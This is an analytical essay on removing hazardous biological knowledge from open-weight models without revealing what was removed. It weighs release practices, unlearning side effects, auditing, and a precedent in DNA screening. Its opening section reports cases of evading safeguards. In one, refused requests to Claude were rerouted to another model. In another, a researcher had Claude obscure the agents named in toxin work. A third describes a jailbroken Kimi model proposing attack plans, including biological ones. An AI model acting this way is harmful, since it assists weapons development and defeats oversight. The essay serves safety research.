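Anthropic's report offers rare evidence of what skilled people do when a model will not help them. It describes five cases, investigated by the company between December 2025 and August 2026, in which researchers used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. All were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Similar work could lead to vaccines or medicines, and the company does not name the institutions, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

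In one case, Anthropic's safety system blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The researchers were using a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from regions where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer built a mechanism to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Part of the research went ahead, and Claude helped edit the results.

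In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's safeguards restricted this work to its weakest models, and the company estimates that those models mostly provided clerical help. A third researcher, who was redesigning toxins for a national program, asked Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports. The safety system hardly interfered with this work because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons.

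These researchers had chosen their subjects before they met any restriction, and when one got in their way, they switched tools rather than subjects. That fits the view that capable people learn little from visible restrictions about what is worth pursuing. Restrictions do change behavior, but here they led the researchers to look for a more permissive model, which is not the change we would expect if the objection were right. The researchers would probably do the same if a model lacked the knowledge altogether.

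The five cases cannot rule out the effect that critics fear. Anthropic was looking for people who used its models for suspicious work, so it would not have seen someone who encountered a refusal by chance, became curious about the subject, and studied it elsewhere. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Refusals are also only a rough proxy for removals, which are harder to notice.

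A person looking for ideas may also find it easier to ask an unrestricted model than to search for gaps in a restricted one. CBS News reported in October 2026 that Mindgard, a security company, had overcome the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When Mindgard told the model to think of a use for its new freedom, the model offered plans for several kinds of attack, including a biological one. Leaving hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model can therefore also draw attention to that knowledge, and the model can then supply some of it.

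Anthropic could discover the misuse on its platform partly because its models are closed, as CBS News pointed out. If an adversary found a gap in an open-weight model's knowledge and chose a topic because of it, the developer would probably never know.

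## Release practices that limit the signal, and what they cost

A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge without advertising it can try to make the removal harder to notice (claim 1), make its topic harder to identify (claim 2), or remove only knowledge of topics already on a public list (claim 3). No release practice acts directly on claim 4, because developers cannot control what adversaries do with what they learn. The table lists ten practices. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of them reduces what an adversary learns from the removal, so the last column gives the nearest evidence.

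| Practice | Claims weakened | What stays exposed | Main cost | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only topics on public hazard lists | 3 | Which listed topics the developer chose | Unlisted hazards stay in the model | Existing research models; no test on adversaries |
| Remove whole domains | 2 | The domain | Harmless knowledge in the domain | Studies of durability and side effects |
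| Add harmless topics as cover | 2 | A shortlist of topics | The harmless topics | None for models; one dataset |
| Filter before training and publish no unfiltered sibling | 1, 2 | Poor results on the subject | Expensive mistakes; no public comparison for researchers | Studies of filtering, none of the signal |
| Train a fresh model instead of editing a published one | 1, 2 | Differences between the two models' answers | A full training run | None for hazardous knowledge |
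| Combine the removal with other changes | 2 | Possibly the topic | Delay; side effects are harder to trace | Experiments with added knowledge only |
| Describe the removal by category | 2, 3 | Whatever outsiders find by testing | Harder replication and checking | Common practice, no test |
| Gate the forget set | 3, for details | The topic, and anything registered users publish | Slower research | Existing practice, no test |
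| Give vetted users managed access to the unrestricted model | 1, 2 | The existence of a fuller model | Vetting, security and excluded users | A proposal; a similar system for DNA orders |
| Share a removal standard among developers | 2, 3 | The standard, if it leaks | Slow agreement and shared mistakes | A proposal; a similar system for DNA orders |

### Public lists and whole domains

The easiest practice is probably to remove only publicly listed topics, which observers expect a developer to remove anyway. But this leaves every unlisted hazard in the model, including any that experts have known about for years, as they had with the Soviet nerve agents.

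Unlearning can remove somewhat more knowledge than it targets. When Li and colleagues unlearned only WMDP's public proxy material, the model also lost the knowledge behind the more hazardous questions they had kept private. A developer might therefore be able to remove some hazardous knowledge without naming it, by unlearning the listed topics around it. This would not help with a hazard in a field that no list covers.

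Removing a whole domain, such as virology, hides which part of it worried the developer. It may also be the stronger safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the filtering experiments so far and concludes that filters covering entire scientific or engineering domains seem more durable than filters for niche topics. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues are less sure about subjects in which dangerous and useful knowledge are intertwined. For example, a model that knew nothing about attacking computers would probably be poor at defending them.

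### Knowledge holes

The main argument against broad removal is that it destroys harmless knowledge, and unlearning can do this even when its target is fairly narrow. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses that standard tests miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer.

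One of the models they examined was the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU. To test it, they took keywords from 200 samples of WMDP's biology texts and had a language model write harmless questions based on them. They discarded invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set, which left 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer. The original model averaged 7.8 and never received a 1, while the unlearned model averaged 4.5 and received a 1 on 45.7% of the questions. Its MMLU score, which developers often cite to show that unlearning did no damage, had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

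The researchers then trained a separate model to write questions that would make the unlearned one fail. After filtering, they had 75 questions, and the unlearned model received a 1 on 98.7% of them. The researchers had kept only questions that produced very bad answers, so this figure does not show how often the model fails on ordinary questions. But some of the failures were on ordinary subjects, such as how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, which the unlearned model could not coherently explain.

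Three other methods also left holes when used to unlearn 50 harmful samples about subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. The resulting models scored 1 on 31.7% to 75.2% of the neighbouring questions.

The holes were hard to repair. When Ko and colleagues retrained one model on the questions it had failed, it no longer scored a 1 on any of the neighbouring questions, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one training method and to 90% with another. They also added failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but after each of three rounds the model failed between 87% and 95% of the questions found by a fresh search.

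The gaps in harmless knowledge may also strengthen the signal. For the RMU model, the questions found by automated search were similar in meaning to those built from keywords, which suggests that the damage clusters around the removed subject. An outsider would then be more likely to find the affected domain by chance, though the surrounding damage might make the exact topic harder to identify. A narrow removal could therefore destroy much of the same harmless knowledge as a broad one and still reveal more.

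Ko and colleagues tested only unlearning. A model trained on filtered data could have gaps in its knowledge too, because a filter also removes documents that mention the subject in passing, but nobody appears to have searched such a model for gaps in this way.

### Harmless topics as cover

A developer could also remove harmless topics so that outsiders cannot tell which removed topic it considers hazardous. Suppose the seaside town makes its model forget nine other landmarks as thoroughly as the windmill. Ned's chance of choosing the right one falls to one in ten, but tourists can no longer use the model to learn about nine places they might want to visit. If the town tried to spare the tourists by choosing park benches for four of the nine, Ned would rule out the benches, and his chance would rise to one in six.

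Unlearning extra biology topics as decoys would have the same weakness. The decoys would work only if they looked dangerous to a knowledgeable reader, and doctors and vaccine researchers need many of the topics that do. An adversary with ten candidate topics could also read about all ten. This proposal remains untested for language models.

LAION-5B, a large dataset of links to captioned images published by the non-profit LAION, offers a precedent. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected images of child abuse. LAION later published a cleaned version without 2,236 such links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. People who hold the old dataset can compare the two versions to see what to delete, but a criminal could make the same comparison to find the images.

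LAION itself judges the comparison safe because it also reveals tens of millions of neutral links, and it notes that many of the suspect links are probably dead. If there were 30 million neutral links, only about one link in 13,000 would be suspect. Removing that many neutral links would also shrink a dataset of 5.5 billion by only about half a percent, whereas a model developer would have to remove whole subjects to hide hazardous knowledge in the same way.

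### Fresh training and combined changes

Outsiders learn the least about which knowledge a developer considers hazardous when the developer filters the data before training and publishes no unfiltered version of the model. Filtering need not take much computing. Casper and colleagues report that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. Mistakes take more computing to fix, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter did not work, and may then have to train the model again.

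Withholding the unfiltered model leaves researchers without a control. O'Brien and colleagues could measure what their filter did because they had also trained a model without it. A company could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, keep both private, and publish the difference in their scores. The result might not hold for a much larger model, but it would be better than no comparison.

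A developer who has already published a model can train a new one from scratch without the topic instead of editing the old one. Outsiders then cannot isolate the change by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but they can still compare the two models' answers. A small research group usually cannot afford to train a large model this way, and anyone who would benefit from a safer version has to wait for it.

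A cheaper alternative is to remove the knowledge from the old model while making other changes, such as adding new languages. Going by Minder and colleagues' results with planted facts, the developer should mix the removal into the other training rather than add it as a separate step, though mixing might also make the removal less thorough. If users complain that the new version is worse at pharmacology, the developer will also have more trouble finding out why.

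### Descriptions, forget sets and managed access

An adversary learns less from a model card that mentions only "advanced virology" than from a list of keywords, but so does a hospital that needs to know which questions the model will answer badly. Many developers don't disclose even a category. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Four did not mention curating data for safety, two had one to three sentences on it, three had a paragraph, and one had a dedicated section. The developers who wrote nothing may still have filtered their data.

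Requiring researchers to register for access to a forget set, as WMDP does, protects the details of what was removed but not the topic. It slows honest researchers a little and works only if everyone who registers is careful. Developers can also keep their most revealing test questions private and publish only the model's score.

Li and colleagues also propose managed access. Approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, could use the unrestricted model over the internet without receiving its weights. This keeps the base model out of public comparisons if the developer never published it. It also makes broad removal easier to justify, because the experts who most need the removed knowledge can still get it.

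Managed access still reveals what was removed, because a notice inviting virologists to apply for the full model shows which subject the public version lacks. The developer must also vet applicants, guard the full model's weights against theft, and decide how to treat students and independent researchers, who may have good reasons for access but no institution to vouch for them.

Managed access can also be a temporary stage. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers give a model to a limited group before publishing its weights, so that they can watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards. During this stage, a developer could hire testers who do not know which topic was removed and see whether they can identify it. If they do so quickly, the developer can still change the model before publishing the weights. Staged release was not mentioned in the documentation for any of the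 ten model families, so this proposal is also untested.

### The case for openness

Most of these practices involve some secrecy, which makes safeguards harder to improve. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight risk management needs openness about research, methods and evaluations, as well as weights. They note that some researchers found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, while another study found a filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The difference is hard to explain because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing it used to do so.

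Outside checks can also correct developers' claims. Papers on tamper-resistant training often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attacked such models, the best methods withstood only several hundred training steps. One step can use several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but a developer that relied on its own figures could still badly overestimate the protection.

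A developer can publish much of what researchers need while revealing little to adversaries about the topic. It can report the share of documents it removed, the general design of its filter and the results of attacks on the model, but withhold the keywords and the documents. Other teams then cannot repeat the removal exactly, and they cannot easily check whether the filter went too far, for example by removing advice on vaccines along with research on pathogens. A developer that uses only public lists can avoid these problems, because it has much less reason to withhold the details.

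### Proving a removal without exposing it

Evidence that a developer removed something can help outsiders find out what it was. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) study this problem for personal data in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, a paper on auditable unlearning. They argue that someone who asks a company to delete their data from a model should be able to get evidence that the company did it.

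Their test compares the original model with the unlearned one. For each word (or part of a word) in an answer, they calculate:

gap = log(probability under the original model) − log(probability under the unlearned model)

They then average the gaps over the whole answer. If the original model gave a word a probability of 50% and the unlearned model gives it 0.5%, the gap is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. If both models give it the same probability, the gap is zero. A deletion is auditable when the gaps for the deleted data are clearly larger than those for other data.

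None of eleven unlearning methods tested on fictional author profiles, news articles and books did well on all four of forgetting, keeping other knowledge, auditability and resistance to leakage. When a method left too small a gap to audit, training the model further to widen it made it easier for outsiders who saw only the model's answers to pick out the deleted data. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect, the outsiders' advantage rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for one method and from 0.10 to 0.30 for another.

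Tiwary and colleagues then hid the gap from users. In their system, the original model drafts each answer, and a program rejects any draft with too large a gap and has the model write another without the offending words. This reduced the outsiders' advantage from as much as 0.37 to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method. But on the news articles, the average score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

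This solution cannot work for open weights, because it needs the original model, which still contains everything. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with the weights of either model could in theory use the widened gap to extract the exact data the developer deleted. They say using the technique in open-weight models "would carry severe privacy risks".

A private audit would resolve part of the conflict. The developer would publish only the unlearned model and show the base model and the forget set to an auditor, who would measure the gap and announce only whether the model passed. The developer often would not need to widen the gap, since most of the eleven methods usually left one large enough to audit. The public would learn almost nothing from the audit itself, but would have to trust the auditor, and any traces in the published weights would remain. If the base model is public, a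 private audit achieves little, because anyone who suspects that a topic was removed can make the same comparison.

An auditor of a filtered model would have to inspect the training data, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it had excluded certain data without revealing its dataset. These proofs currently require far too much computing for models with billions of parameters and trillions of data points, and the researchers expect them to be useful only in niche cases.

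### Hidden hazard lists in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for anything dangerous, and they face a similar question about how much of a hazard list to reveal. SecureDNA, a free screening system, compares orders with a hidden database. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) say they wanted scientists to be able to add new dangers without having to "make emerging future threats credible by including them in a public screening list". This reason for secrecy closely resembles the objection to visible removals.

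The company's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each piece with a random value. It sends the disguised pieces to several servers, which each apply their share of a secret key without being able to read the DNA. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a code for each piece, and sends the codes to a database of codes made in the same way from hazardous sequences and their predicted variants. If the codes match, the company receives a warning or a refusal. No single server holds the whole key, and the servers limit how many pieces anyone can submit, so an outsider cannot reconstruct the list by trying every possible sequence.

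When Baum and colleagues described SecureDNA, its database contained only publicly known hazards, so the system was not yet using its ability to hide others. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, later found a weakness that could let an attacker get around the limits if a company's software connected to a malicious server. SecureDNA fixed it in version 1.1.0. The SecureDNA team told the researchers that hiding the database was not very important, partly because most known hazards are already in public documents, but that secrecy mattered for the few new ones not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues still considered secrecy an important goal and noted that SecureDNA could be much simpler without it.

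The discovery of this weakness is also an argument for publishing methods. Cryptographers had proved the underlying mathematics secure, but outsiders found a flaw in how the software used it. They were able to find it because SecureDNA had published most of its code, though not the part that generates the database.

Outsiders can also check screening by its results. Since August 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, has run monthly tests through partners including SecureDNA. Each test has 1,000 DNA sequences, of which 200 are hazardous, 200 are harmless and 600 are ungraded. A DNA company can take the test without revealing its hazard database. An auditor could similarly test a model with private questions and publish only the score.

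Under SecureDNA's form of managed access, a laboratory's biosafety officer can approve a digital permit that lets the laboratory's researchers order particular hazardous sequences. Model developers could likewise rely on institutions that already supervise researchers, instead of vetting every applicant themselves.

But an open-weight model cannot protect a hidden list the way SecureDNA does. SecureDNA can limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can ask it millions of questions without anyone knowing.

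DNA screening is a closer precedent for a removal standard shared by several developers. If they all removed the same topics, a gap in one model would reflect the group's standard rather than one company's private research, and comparing their models would not expose it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common screening protocol, and Baum and colleagues estimate that they monitor about 80% of DNA synthesis worldwide. A voluntary standard can evidently spread widely, but a customer can still order from a company that does not screen or, according to Sherman and colleagues, buy a synthesis machine for less than $50,000. An adversary could similarly use a model from a developer outside the agreement, or compare it with a member's model to find the shared gap. Any mistake in the standard would also appear in every member's model.

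Such a standard would be hard to hide from the developers themselves. SecureDNA can search for exact pieces of DNA, but a text filter can't rely on exact matches because people can describe the same dangerous idea in many different ways. A developer would also see which documents the filter rejected and could work out much of the list from them.

### Three invented releases

A university team has unlearned hazardous biology from a popular open-weight model and wants to publish the unlearned version so that others can test the method. Because the original is public, the new version offers almost no protection against a determined adversary, and anyone can compare the two.

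- The team could publish the model openly. If it removed only the WMDP topics, a comparison would mostly lead to topics that specialists have already named in public, and other researchers could try to break the method.
- It could give the weights only to registered researchers. This makes sense if the forget set includes unlisted material, but fewer people would look for flaws.
- It could unlearn a harmless subject instead, such as the rules of cricket. Anyone could then repeat the whole experiment, though a method that works on cricket might fail on biology, where harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap more.

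Open publication seems best for listed topics, but the team should keep the weights private for an unlisted topic, since the public would lose hardly any protection.

A company is about to train an open-weight model and wants to filter hazardous biology out of the training data. It has not published an unfiltered version.

- It could filter all of virology and describe the removal by category. Outsiders would learn little, and the safeguard would probably last longer, but medical students would get a worse model.
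- It could filter only a few narrow topics. The model would be more useful, but the safeguard might be weaker, and anyone who found the gap would be closer to what worried the company.
- It could publish an unfiltered sibling as well. Researchers could then measure exactly what the filter did, but adversaries could download the sibling and get the missing knowledge.

The broad filter looks like the best option unless many of the company's users work in biology. If they do, the company could offer them managed access to an unfiltered model, though it would have to pay for a second training run and keep the unfiltered weights secure. In either case, the company could train a private pair of small models for an auditor to compare, and publish how much data it removed.

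A developer published an open-weight model last year. Its specialists have since decided that one topic, which appears on no public list, is dangerous. A second version with knowledge of that topic removed is nearly ready, and people can still download the first.

- The developer could unlearn just that topic. Someone who compared the versions might identify it and could then ask the first version about it. This is worth considering only if the second version is so much more capable that it could give help the first could not.
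- It could leave the topic in. This sends no signal and loses little protection if the versions are about equally capable. If the new version is much stronger, it could also be much more dangerous.
- It could remove the whole surrounding field. If the field has 64 topics, an outsider who identified the field but had no other clues would have a one in 64 chance of guessing which topic prompted the removal. Users would lose the other 63.
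- It could offer the second version only over the internet for now, and leave the field out of the training data for a third version. It could then monitor use and change the safeguards, but people who need to run the model on their own computers would have to wait.

Taking the first version off the developer's website would make it a little harder to find, but copies would remain elsewhere, and the withdrawal might attract attention. If the two versions are similarly capable, leaving the topic in until a broader removal is possible seems better than singling it out. If the second is much more capable, the developer should remove the whole field or delay publishing the weights.
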